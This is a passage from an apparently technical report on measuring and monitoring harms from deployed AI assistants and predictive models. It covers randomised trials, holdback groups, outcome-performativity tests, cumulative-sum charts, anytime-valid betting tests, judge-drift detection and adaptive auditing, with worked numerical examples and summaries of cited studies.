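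Randomising conversations instead of users can reverse the result. In another earlier example, the new version had a lower fresh fault rate than the old one, 1.8% instead of 2%, but its replies were so confident that users stopped correcting them. When each user has only one version, the new one produces about 203 faults per 1,000 conversations and the old one about 177. Suppose instead that every user meets both versions in different conversations, and the confident replies make people less careful in general, so they correct a quarter of the errors whichever version they are using. The new version then produces about 180 faults per 1,000 conversations and the old one about 199. The company would conclude that the new version reduces faults, although releasing it to everyone would increase them.

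Randomising users avoids this mistake, but people who work together can still affect each other. If one colleague's assistant writes a wrong date into a shared plan, another colleague's assistant may repeat it. The company can give the whole team the same version, but then it has far fewer independent units to compare.

### Holdback groups, alternating periods and encouragement

A holdback group consists of randomly chosen users who keep the earlier system while others receive the new one. Keeping the group for months reveals effects that a short test would miss or exaggerate. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one of five versions of a model for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. In the first session, participants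 rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, so a one-day test would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth.

To maintain a holdback group, the company has to keep the old version running alongside the new one, and it should apply security fixes to both. If it releases five updates while the holdback group stays on the original version, the comparison measures only their combined effect, so the company can't tell from it which update caused the harm.

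When users are too closely connected to split into separate groups, a company can switch everyone between the old and new versions in successive periods, such as weeks, in random order. This works only if the effects of one period fade before the next. Suppose the new version raises harm by two percentage points, and half of that increase lasts through the following week on the old version. The comparison will then show a rise of only one point. Leaving a gap between periods helps, but effects on people may fade slowly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. Two weeks after the longer break ended, the group that took it was still less lonely than the other group.

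Sometimes a company can't decide who uses a feature, but can randomly encourage people to try it. Suppose it invites a random half of its users to switch on a source-checking feature. Of those invited, 30% use it and 1.8% suffer harm. Of the rest, 10% use it and 2% suffer harm. The invitation raised use by 20 percentage points and lowered harm by 0.2 points, so the estimated effect of the feature is

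−0.2 ÷ 0.20 = −1 percentage point

among people who used it because of the invitation. The estimate assumes that the invitation put nobody off the feature and affected harm only by getting people to use it. An invitation that warns about wrong answers would break the second assumption, because it might prompt people to check answers themselves.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues resembles an encouragement design. They paid people at a rate of $40 a week to abstain from AI and blocked 36 AI services in the browser, but participants could still use AI elsewhere. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. A fair comparison includes everyone assigned to each group, because people who give up AI for two weeks may differ from those who don't.

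### Testing whether a prediction changes the outcome

Some systems produce predictions that people act on. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and offer extra help to those with a low chance. If the help works, the prediction has changed the outcome it was about, an effect called outcome performativity. Comparing the graduation rates of students with high and low predicted chances can't detect this effect, because a useful model gives low predictions mainly to students who were already likely to drop out.

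Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a randomised test called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), which an organisation can run before it trains a model:

1. Give each case one of two predictions by tossing a coin.
2. Let people act on the prediction, and record whether the outcome occurs.
3. Compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test.

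A difference larger than chance would explain indicates that the predictions affect outcomes.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. A follow-up appointment can prevent a return, which makes a correct warning look wrong. A hospital that randomised the appointments could measure the model's accuracy with and without follow-up. To learn whether the model helps patients, the hospital would instead randomise which clinicians see the predictions.

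Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases in each OPAB group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and 3.841 is the chi-squared value needed for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 1% and 1.2%,

N = 3.841 × 0.043516 ÷ 0.000008 ≈ 20,900.

This number is too small for a dependable test. The derivation fills a table with the average result for each group and sets the table's chi-squared value equal to the threshold. In a real experiment, chance makes the observed difference smaller than average about half the time, so the test would miss a real difference of this size in about half of all experiments (about 50% power).

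Researchers usually want at least 80% power. Replacing the threshold of 3.841 (1.96²) with 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², gives about 42,600 cases per group. A company would need the same number per group to distinguish harm rates of 1% and 1.2% between two versions of an assistant. If nearly all the users of a very large product receive the new version, a holdback group of a little over 20,000 is enough, because the larger group adds almost no sampling error.

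Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of outcome rates that a test can't reliably distinguish with a given number of cases. With 10,000 cases per group and a rate of 1% in one group, the region covers rates from about 0.74% to 1.3% in the other. The boundary comes from the same formula, so the test would miss a difference right on the boundary about half the time.

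OPAB also assumes that predictions have the same kind of effect on everyone. Suppose a "high risk" label reduces harm from 4% to 2% among beginners, who become more careful, but raises it from 2% to 4% among experts, who find the label irritating and ignore later warnings. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 3% with or without the label, and the test detects no effect. The test can therefore provide evidence of an effect but can't rule one out. Analysts can test groups such as beginners and experts separately, but this requires more cases. Late outcomes and wrong labels can also distort the result.

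Gower-Winter and Krempl used real data from the Open Bandit Dataset, part of which was collected while an online fashion shop placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). This tests the effect of page layout, which is only a stand-in for the effect of a prediction about a person.

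The effect for men was tiny and clicks were rare, so OPAB detected it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. When the researchers balanced the data by discarding most of the cases without clicks, OPAB detected the effect in 23% of samples of 1,000. A company would still have to run most of the experiment, because it can balance the data only after exposing enough people to collect the rare outcomes.

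### Repeated conversations with the same user

The calculation of 42,600 assumes independent cases. If a company randomises users and then counts harmful conversations, it has to multiply that number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 conversations per user (m) and a correlation between them of 0.1 (ρ), the design effect is

1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

Each group then needs about 123,500 conversations (42,600 × 2.9) from about 6,200 users. An analyst who ignored the correlation would recruit only 2,130 users per group and probably miss the effect.

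Observing the same users for longer is a poor substitute for recruiting more of them. With 40 conversations each, the company would still need about 5,200 users per group. Even with unlimited conversations, it would need about 4,260.

### What long chatbot trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which 981 people completed. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal topics.

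The first version of the report, from March 2025, found that people using the voices were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people using text, after adjusting for time spent. But people spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time removes any effect a voice had by making people talk longer, just as separating light and heavy users hid the 12 extra harms in the earlier table. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated report found that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes.

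People who chose to talk for longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than those who talked less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month may have made some people both talk more and feel lonelier. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reported the trial alongside an automated analysis of more than three million ordinary conversations. That analysis shows how people use the product at a much larger scale, but it doesn't settle whether longer use caused the harm, because nobody randomised use there either.

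The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the conditions, which they acknowledge could be due to holidays or the season. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include such a group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, but a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

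Newer trials have found effects of assigned conditions, mostly on how people relate to AI and to each other. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants with the warmer versions rated their sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher out of 100. About one additional person in every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers found no difference in emotional or social health after a month. They also recruited 1,506 people for a single session, but didn't randomise who had one session and who had a month of use, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence.

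*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest, three weeks with a sycophantic assistant left people nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social lives. Most people preferred sycophantic replies when they could choose the style of reply, so their preference would have been a poor guide to this drop in satisfaction.

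Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of having an assistant at all. They paid ChatGPT users to stop using it, assigning some to stop for two weeks and others for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small difference, and that group met others in person more often. The trial found no significant effect on mood or time spent working. Because participants already used ChatGPT and were willing to stop for money, the results may not apply to people who depend on it more or have never used it.

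### People who leave and people outside the trial

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the comparison can fail if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 users to each version of a product. The new version harms 120 of them and the old one harms 100. Before the final survey, 60 of the users harmed by the new version stop using it, compared with 20 of those harmed by the old one, and nobody else leaves. Among those who answer the survey, the harm rate is 6.4% for the new version (60 of 940) and 8.2% for the old one (80 of 980). The new version looks safer, even though it harmed more people, because it caused more of them to leave before the survey.

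Only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial (39%) completed it, whereas Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants. The MIT and OpenAI researchers also excluded people for their behaviour after assignment, such as missing three daily tasks in a row or not keeping to their assigned text or voice mode. If a condition made such behaviour more likely, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

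In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group, which may explain the gap. An analysis that gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left produced similar results. Such weighting corrects for dropout if the recorded characteristics explain who left, but not if people left because of an unmeasured change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study without random assignment, also corrected statistically for dropout, because only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users returned about a year later.

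A company can rely less on such corrections by contacting everyone it assigned, including people who have left. It should also report how the result would change if those it couldn't reach had suffered more harm than the rest.

Effects on people outside a trial are harder to track. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Those friends and relatives gave up time and may have enjoyed it, but the trial measured neither. If some of them had been in the one-day group, the extra company would also have made the two groups look more alike. Retraining can link groups in a similar way. If a company retrains its earlier system on conversations with the new one, the holdback group no longer has the earlier system.

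### Rare harms and known faults

Even a large trial may be too small to detect rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no cases. To detect a doubling from one case in 10,000 people to two, with 80% power, a company would need about 235,000 people in each group. To detect a 10% increase from the same rate, it would need over 16 million in each. Only the largest products have enough users for that. A smaller company would have to measure something more common, such as dangerous advice, and assume that it rises and falls with the harm.

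A trial also causes some of the harm it measures. If the new version raises the monthly rate from 1% to 1.2%, about 85 of the 42,600 people who receive it will suffer harm they would have avoided with the old version. Releasing it to a million people without a trial would cause 2,000 extra cases a month. The trial can be justified if the harms are minor and reversible, the company doesn't know which version is safer, and participants have agreed to take part. Fang and colleagues obtained participants' consent, watched for extreme use and gave them information about mental health support. Ordinary users of a product may not know they are in an experiment, and people like the tenant's landlord have no chance to agree.

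Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that an effect may be too subtle to detect without an unacceptable number of random predictions. They suggest that deploying a predictive model may then be inappropriate, unless another method can detect the effect.

A company shouldn't randomise a severe fault that it already knows about. If a new version recommends dangerous doses of a medicine, giving it to half of the users would put them at risk for the sake of a more precise estimate, and the right decision is to withdraw it whatever the estimate turns out to be. Several safer comparisons remain:

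- **Replay:** The faulty and repaired versions answer the same stored conversations, and no user sees the replies.
- **Competing repairs:** The company removes the fault for everyone, then randomly assigns two repairs that both appear safe. This shows which repair works better, but not how much harm the fault caused.
- **Random order of restoration:** The company switches off medical answers for everyone, then restores them with the repaired version to randomly chosen groups in turn. People who are still waiting provide a comparison with having no medical answers.
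- **Past exposure:** The company compares people who happened to receive the faulty version early with those who were due to receive it later. If the original rollout was random, this is as good as a planned trial of the same length. If the company began with its most active users, the comparison has the same weakness as any other between heavy and light users.

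## When can an alarm be trusted if the system shapes its own data?

A randomised comparison ends after a planned number of cases, but a fault can appear at any time. A company therefore also needs a monitor that runs as long as the product does and raises an alarm soon after something goes wrong. Every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the weeks are independent, a company that runs a standard test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

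Limiting false alarms is harder when the system changes the data, because a warning that prevents harm can itself set off an alarm.

### How a cumulative-sum chart works

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence until they amount to a clear sign of trouble. Suppose a hospital requires at least 60% of its high-risk warnings to be correct. Each wrong warning adds 0.6 to a running total, and each correct one subtracts 0.4. If exactly 60% of warnings are correct, these changes cancel out on average. If accuracy falls to 50%, the total rises by about 10 for every 100 warnings.

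The chart's total never falls below zero, so years of good results can't hide a new fault. The hospital raises an alarm when the total passes a control limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real fault.

Feng and colleagues set the limits for their charts by simulating many sequences of patients for whom the model only just met its standard. They chose limits that 10% of these sequences would cross at some point over 4,000 patients, and spread that 10% evenly over the period. The guarantee on false alarms therefore covers the whole period, not just a single check, but ends after the 4,000th patient.

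### Why a useful warning can look inaccurate

Feng and colleagues applied these charts to their hypothetical readmission model. Clinicians see a patient's predicted risk of returning within 30 days and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. The invented figures below show what happens if follow-up halves the risk and clinicians offer it mostly to high-risk patients.

| | Predicted to return | Predicted not to return |
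|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would return without follow-up | 600 | 100 |
| Receive follow-up | 800 | 200 |
| Actually return | 360 | 90 |
| Accuracy if nobody had follow-up | 60% | 90% |
| Observed accuracy | 36% | 91% |

A chart with a 60% standard would soon raise an alarm about the high-risk predictions, even though they have not become worse. For the low-risk predictions, a chart could miss a real decline. If the share of patients predicted to be low-risk who would return without follow-up rose from 10% to 11%, the hospital would still observe an accuracy of 90.1%, so a chart with a 90% standard would not raise an alarm.

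### Correcting for the treatment

The hospital wants to know how many high-risk patients would return without follow-up, but it can observe this only in the 200 who had none. As with random review, it can weight each of them by one divided by the probability of observing that outcome. Let A = 0 if a patient has no follow-up, Y(0) = 1 if the patient would return without it, and p be the probability of no follow-up for a patient with record X. The average weighted result for such patients is

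E[1(A = 0) × Y(0) ÷ p, given X] = p × E[Y(0), given X] ÷ p = E[Y(0), given X],

where 1(A = 0) equals 1 for patients without follow-up and 0 for the rest. In the example, p is 0.2, so each patient has a weight of 5. Of the 200 patients without follow-up, 120 returned, and 120 × 5 gives the correct figure of 600.

For each high-risk patient, the hospital adds 0.6 minus the weighted result to the chart's total. A patient who returns without follow-up changes the total by 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, and every other high-risk patient adds 0.6. These changes again average zero when the model just meets its standard, but their variance is 11 times what it would be if the hospital could see every patient's outcome without follow-up. If only half the patients had follow-up, the ratio would be 3.5.

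The correction depends on three assumptions:

- **No hidden reasons for treatment:** Among patients with the same record, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to who would return. This fails if a doctor offers follow-up to patients who seem frail but doesn't record their frailty.
- **Some chance of each option:** Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving follow-up and some chance of going without. A more accurate model makes this less likely, because clinicians have more reason to follow it every time.
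- **Correct probabilities:** If the hospital randomises follow-up, it sets the probabilities itself. Otherwise it has to estimate them in a preliminary period after it starts using the model, and then check that clinicians' habits haven't changed.

Randomisation removes hidden reasons for treatment, but it doesn't remove every effect of a prediction. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had labelled high-risk. The label would then make the predicted outcome more likely, and weighting by the probability of follow-up wouldn't correct for this effect.

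### Three standards for the same model

The hospital also has to decide what counts as a decline. Feng and colleagues compared three criteria, which they call causal because each concerns the outcome under a particular treatment.

| Criterion | Standard the model must meet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | High-risk and low-risk predictions are correct often enough across all patients | A decline in one group can disappear in the average |
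| Subgroup accuracy | The same holds within each group the hospital has chosen | The hospital needs more data and may choose the wrong groups |
| Over-confidence | No predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance | An alarm doesn't show how much accuracy fell, and the model may have been over-confident from the start |

For example, if the tolerance is two percentage points, a model breaches the over-confidence criterion when it predicts an 80% risk for patients whose true risk is 70%. The model predicts each patient's risk with and without follow-up, so the hospital can compare the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. This comparison needs no weights, so the hospital doesn't have to estimate the probability of treatment or ensure that every kind of patient could receive either option. With data from ordinary care, the hospital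 still has to assume that clinicians had no hidden reasons for their choices.

Each criterion can use data from ordinary care or from randomised follow-up, which gives six monitoring procedures. Feng and colleagues tested these and an unadjusted monitor in 12 simulated settings. After the 500th patient, they changed the true risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected outcomes with or without follow-up. It applied to all patients, to a group that the monitor tracked, or to a group that only partly matched the tracked one. Every change breached all three criteria, so every procedure should have raised an alarm.

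The unadjusted monitor was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed wasn't a sign of quality, because the observed accuracy of high-risk predictions had dropped once clinicians started using the model, before the simulated fault began.

Among the adjusted procedures, those using the over-confidence criterion were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be greater when the change was small or affected fewer patients. This is partly because they avoid the noise from large weights, and partly because their criterion is the strictest, so a problem in a small group is enough to breach it. The alarm limits don't explain the result, because they were set in a way that made the other two criteria more sensitive than usual. But every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50%, which makes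 existing predictions over-confident, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of fault.

Randomisation sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. In ordinary care, the simulated clinicians followed the model closely: if it predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the patient had a 95% chance of receiving it, compared with 73% under randomisation. Across all patients, however, a smaller share received follow-up in ordinary care than under randomisation. Changes in outcomes without follow-up were therefore detected sooner in ordinary care, while randomisation helped to detect changes in outcomes with follow-up.

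Randomisation helped the average and subgroup criteria more because it made their weights less extreme. The over-confidence criterion performed about equally well with randomised data and data from ordinary care, so Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use ordinary-care data for that criterion in this case. The hospital would then not have to randomise patients, but nobody can verify from the data that clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions.

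### Monitoring only the untreated

An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), tried to avoid weights by comparing predicted and actual risk only among patients who received standard care and no extra treatment, since the prediction hadn't altered their outcomes. These patients tend to have low predicted risks, so their overall complication rate would be misleading. The researchers instead checked whether patients with the same predicted risk continued to have the same complication rate.

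This works if clinicians have no hidden reasons for treating some patients and not others. The paper's main addition is to show that it also works if the bias from hidden reasons stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but clinicians treat the sickest of them, so only 25% of the untreated patients have a complication. If the true risk rises to 40% and the gap remains five points, the rate among untreated patients will rise to 35%. The hospital will measure the ten-point increase correctly even though both figures are too low.

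The gap may not stay constant when it matters most, because a clinician who suspects that the model has become unreliable may start to give more weight to other signs of illness. In the worst simulation of this kind, where clinicians changed their habits just as the risk changed, the chance of detecting the change in risk dropped by 30%.

Clinicians' trust in the model can also delay an alarm. The researchers simulated clinicians who ignored the predictions, clinicians who treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone above 50% and almost nobody below. When the change was greatest among high-risk patients, more trust led to much later alarms, because most of the affected patients were treated and dropped out of the monitored group. More trust made little difference when the change was equally large among low-risk patients. A company would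 face the same problem if it checked a detector of dangerous advice only on conversations where it showed no warning.

Retraining delayed alarms too. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 observations later for a retrained model than for a fixed one. After a small change, fewer than half of the simulations with retraining raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model. The hospital has to use separate data for retraining and monitoring, or the false-alarm guarantee may fail.

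### Tests that allow continuous checking

A company may not know in advance how long it will monitor a product. Some newer tests limit the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited period, however often the company looks at the results. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, explain them as a series of bets against the claim that the system is working properly. The evidence starts at 1. After each case, the analyst multiplies it by

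1 + bet × (outcome − limit).

Suppose the claim is that the chance of harm is at most 1%. The outcome is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. With a bet of 10, a harm multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.99 = 10.9, and a case without harm multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. If the chance of harm is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1,

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A company that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

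If two of the first ten cases are harmful, the evidence is 10.9² × 0.9⁸, or about 51, so the company will have raised an alarm. A single harm can't trigger an alarm, but two within the first 18 cases always do.

The analyst can change the size of the bet as results come in, as long as each bet depends only on earlier cases. Large bets detect severe problems quickly but can miss moderate ones. With a bet of 10, the evidence tends to shrink unless the harm rate is above about 4%. A bet of 1 multiplies the evidence by 1.99 after a harm and by 0.99 otherwise. It would detect a 2% harm rate after about 800 cases on average.

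A long period without harm can also make the test slow to respond. With a bet of 10, 100 cases without harm lower the evidence so much that it would take six harms in quick succession to trigger an alarm. One remedy is to split the initial evidence among many tests that start on different dates and add up their results.

Harms that appear late can also distort the evidence. The tenant lost her rent weeks after the conversation, so if the company had counted her case immediately, it would have wrongly multiplied the evidence by 0.9. The company should wait for a fixed period before counting any case, even though this delays alarms.

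### What the limit has to apply to

The guarantee holds if the chance of harm in the next case never exceeds 1%, given everything observed so far. The cases don't need to be independent, so users can change their questions, learn from each other or react to earlier answers. But when earlier outputs affect later failures, the chance of harm can rise above 1% in some cases even if the average rate is acceptable.

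Suppose that every conversation has two replies. In 1% of conversations both replies are harmful, and in the rest neither is. On average, 1% of replies are harmful, but a harmful first reply is always followed by another. If the company counts each reply as a case, one bad conversation multiplies the evidence by 10.9², or about 119. One bad conversation among the first nine is therefore enough to trigger an alarm. The chance of at least one is 8.6%, already above the promised 5%.

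The alarm is correct if the company wants to know whether any reply has more than a 1% chance of harm given what came before, but false if it wants to know whether more than 1% of conversations go wrong. To answer the second question, the company should count each conversation once, so that a bad conversation multiplies the evidence by only 10.9.

Even a conversation may be too small a unit if a user's trust or the assistant's memory carries over to the next one, in which case the company can count each user once over a fixed period. To monitor the fresh fault rate, it can instead count only replies that follow a sound prefix. In every case, it has to choose the unit and the limit before looking at the results.

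Companies often monitor several groups at once, such as users of different languages. Bharti and colleagues compared ways to combine the evidence from these groups. Averaging works well when only a few groups have a problem, while multiplying is faster when most do. In simulations with 250 groups, multiplying was the fastest method when 75% of them had a fault, but it raised no alarm within 1,000 steps when very few did. An equal mixture of the two methods was nearly as fast as the better one in both situations.

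Multiplying the groups' evidence together is risky when the same event affects several groups, a problem that averaging avoids. Suppose two groups each have a 1% chance of harm at each step, and their harms always occur together. If each group's evidence is multiplied by 10.9 after a harm and by 0.9 otherwise, the average multiplier for the combined evidence is 0.01 × 10.9² + 0.99 × 0.9², or about 1.99. The combined evidence therefore nearly doubles on average at every step, even though both groups meet the limit.

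### Has the system changed, or the judge?

A company that scores conversations with a judge model may get an alarm because the judge has changed. Rescoring old conversations would show this, but the judge's provider can update the model without notice, so the company may not know to rescore them.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting changes in the judge with anchors, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores some of the anchors, and a separate betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the product or its users can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

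The company then blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a set number of cases after it. Otherwise it blames the product. The company waits for those extra cases because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the main alarm first.

Li tested the method on assistant replies and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge changed after the 300th item. In one test, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and gave slightly more generous scores. The table compares the betting test with two older methods that used the same anchor scores.

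| Test | False alarms when nothing changed (replies / summaries) | Detected the more generous judge (replies / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test on recent scores, repeated after every new score | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, an older sequential test | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The repeated standard test seemed good at detecting the change, but it raised so many false alarms that its alarms were weak evidence of a change. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms, but it missed most of the changes and needed extra data to set its alarm threshold.

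The more generous judge was an easy test of whether the method identifies the right cause, because the main monitor checked only for falling scores. Li therefore also tested the original judge with a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams of assistant replies. Extending the period to 300 items reduced this to 10. For summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the same extension reduced the errors from five to none.

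In half of those streams, the product had also become worse. The method still counts "judge" as the right answer there because the scores aren't reliable enough to assess the product, so the company should recheck the product after fixing the judge. The method also needs enough anchors. In a test with a simulated harsher judge, it never wrongly blamed the product on assistant replies when it had 200 anchors and rescored one after every five items. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it blamed the product for 48 of 60 changes that affected only the judge.

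Anchors can't reveal every problem with a judge. If users start having longer conversations with more mistakes in the earlier turns, an unchanged judge may score these less accurately while scoring the old anchors as before. The company would then blame the product for a weakness in the judge. Regularly adding new examples with human scores would help, but the company would have to calculate a new baseline each time.

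### A few human labels and many from a model

Human labels are more trustworthy than a judge model's, but they are expensive. Prediction-powered monitoring uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of cheap ones. Suppose a judge finds faults in 6% of 15,000 conversations that nobody has reviewed. In a separate random sample of 1,000, people find faults in 4% and the judge in 5%. The judge's rate is one percentage point too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the larger group is

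6% + (4% − 5%) = 5%.

The correction works on average even with a poor judge, but the estimate is then less precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous monitor based on this principle. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the system's average error rate since release exceeds the highest plausible value of its original rate by more than a set tolerance. The method also adjusts how much it relies on the judge, using only earlier data.

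In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. The average error rate passed the acceptable level at step 280. At each step, the monitor received one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. Using both, it raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. Better judge models brought the average alarm forward, from about step 509 with the weakest one tested to about step 450 with GPT-4.1. The gain is useful but modest, since most of the delay after step 280 remained.

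Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free because it doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy or on how conditions change over time. It does assume that the samples are independent and that the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step come from the same population. Several replies from one conversation wouldn't be independent, so a company should sample whole conversations, and preferably only one per user. The labelled and unlabelled cases would come from different populations if the company had people label conversations that drew complaints and let the judge label the rest.

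The average since release can also hide a recent rise in faults. Suppose an assistant's fault rate is 1% for 300 days and then jumps to 3%, and the company tolerates an average of 1.5%. If traffic is steady, the average won't pass that level for another 100 days. A company that needs to react faster should use a test designed to detect a recent change.

### Letting an auditor choose the next case

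Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a fault that affects only certain requests. An auditor would rather test a few cases, notice a weakness and look for more like it. This makes the usual statistics invalid, because the auditor chooses both the cases and the stopping point after seeing earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that betting tests can remain valid when the auditor makes these choices.

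The auditor tests the claim that the system performs well enough in every group that makes up at least a certain share of requests (5% in the experiments). Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy in a suspicious group is only 63%. Each wrong answer would multiply the evidence by 0.37 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.2, and each correct one by 0.63 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would push the evidence past 20, the threshold for rejecting the claim.

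Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system with a weakness in chemistry questions. An automated auditor that learned from earlier results found the weakness far more often than one that sampled evenly across subjects. An auditor given the weakness's location in advance needed only about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. Its answers agreed with people's 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in each of 28 categories. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

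A system can also pass such an audit, but only after the auditor has had a set number of cases to find a weakness. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed systems with a serious fault. A pass therefore shows that one auditor's strategy didn't reveal a fault, and it is good evidence of safety only if that strategy would probably have revealed one if it existed.

The method can't estimate how often a system fails in normal use, because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. It also assumes that a result depends only on the current request and not on earlier tests. An assistant that remembers conversations would break this assumption, so the auditor should start each test with an empty memory and treat the whole prefix as part of the request. Even then, an audit of single replies would find the assistant's wrong answer about the notice period in the tenant's lease but not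 her resulting loss, which depended on whether she believed the answer.

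## How can these designs explain a rise in recorded harm?

An alert shows that a measure has crossed a limit, but not why. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping website that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. An alert goes off because the logs show fewer visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the traffic, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger users away, the engineers need to retrain the model. If a change in data format has corrupted the logs, they need to repair the software. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineers have to check other records, such as error logs and campaign dates.

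With an AI assistant, the cause may also be something the assistant did earlier. In the invented investigation below, a company releases a new model to most of its users and keeps a random holdback group on the old one. Reviewers label random samples of replies. They call a reply a harmful turn if someone who acted on it would probably suffer harm, so they can also label replayed replies that no user received. Before the release, they found 100 harmful turns per 100,000 replies. After the release, they find 160 per 100,000 with the new model, which triggers an alarm.

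### Splitting the rise into parts

The company confirms that the labelling rules and the judge model haven't changed, then measures two more rates. The holdback group, which still uses the old model, now has 110 harmful turns per 100,000 replies. When the new model answers the holdback group's stored prefixes, the rate is 130.

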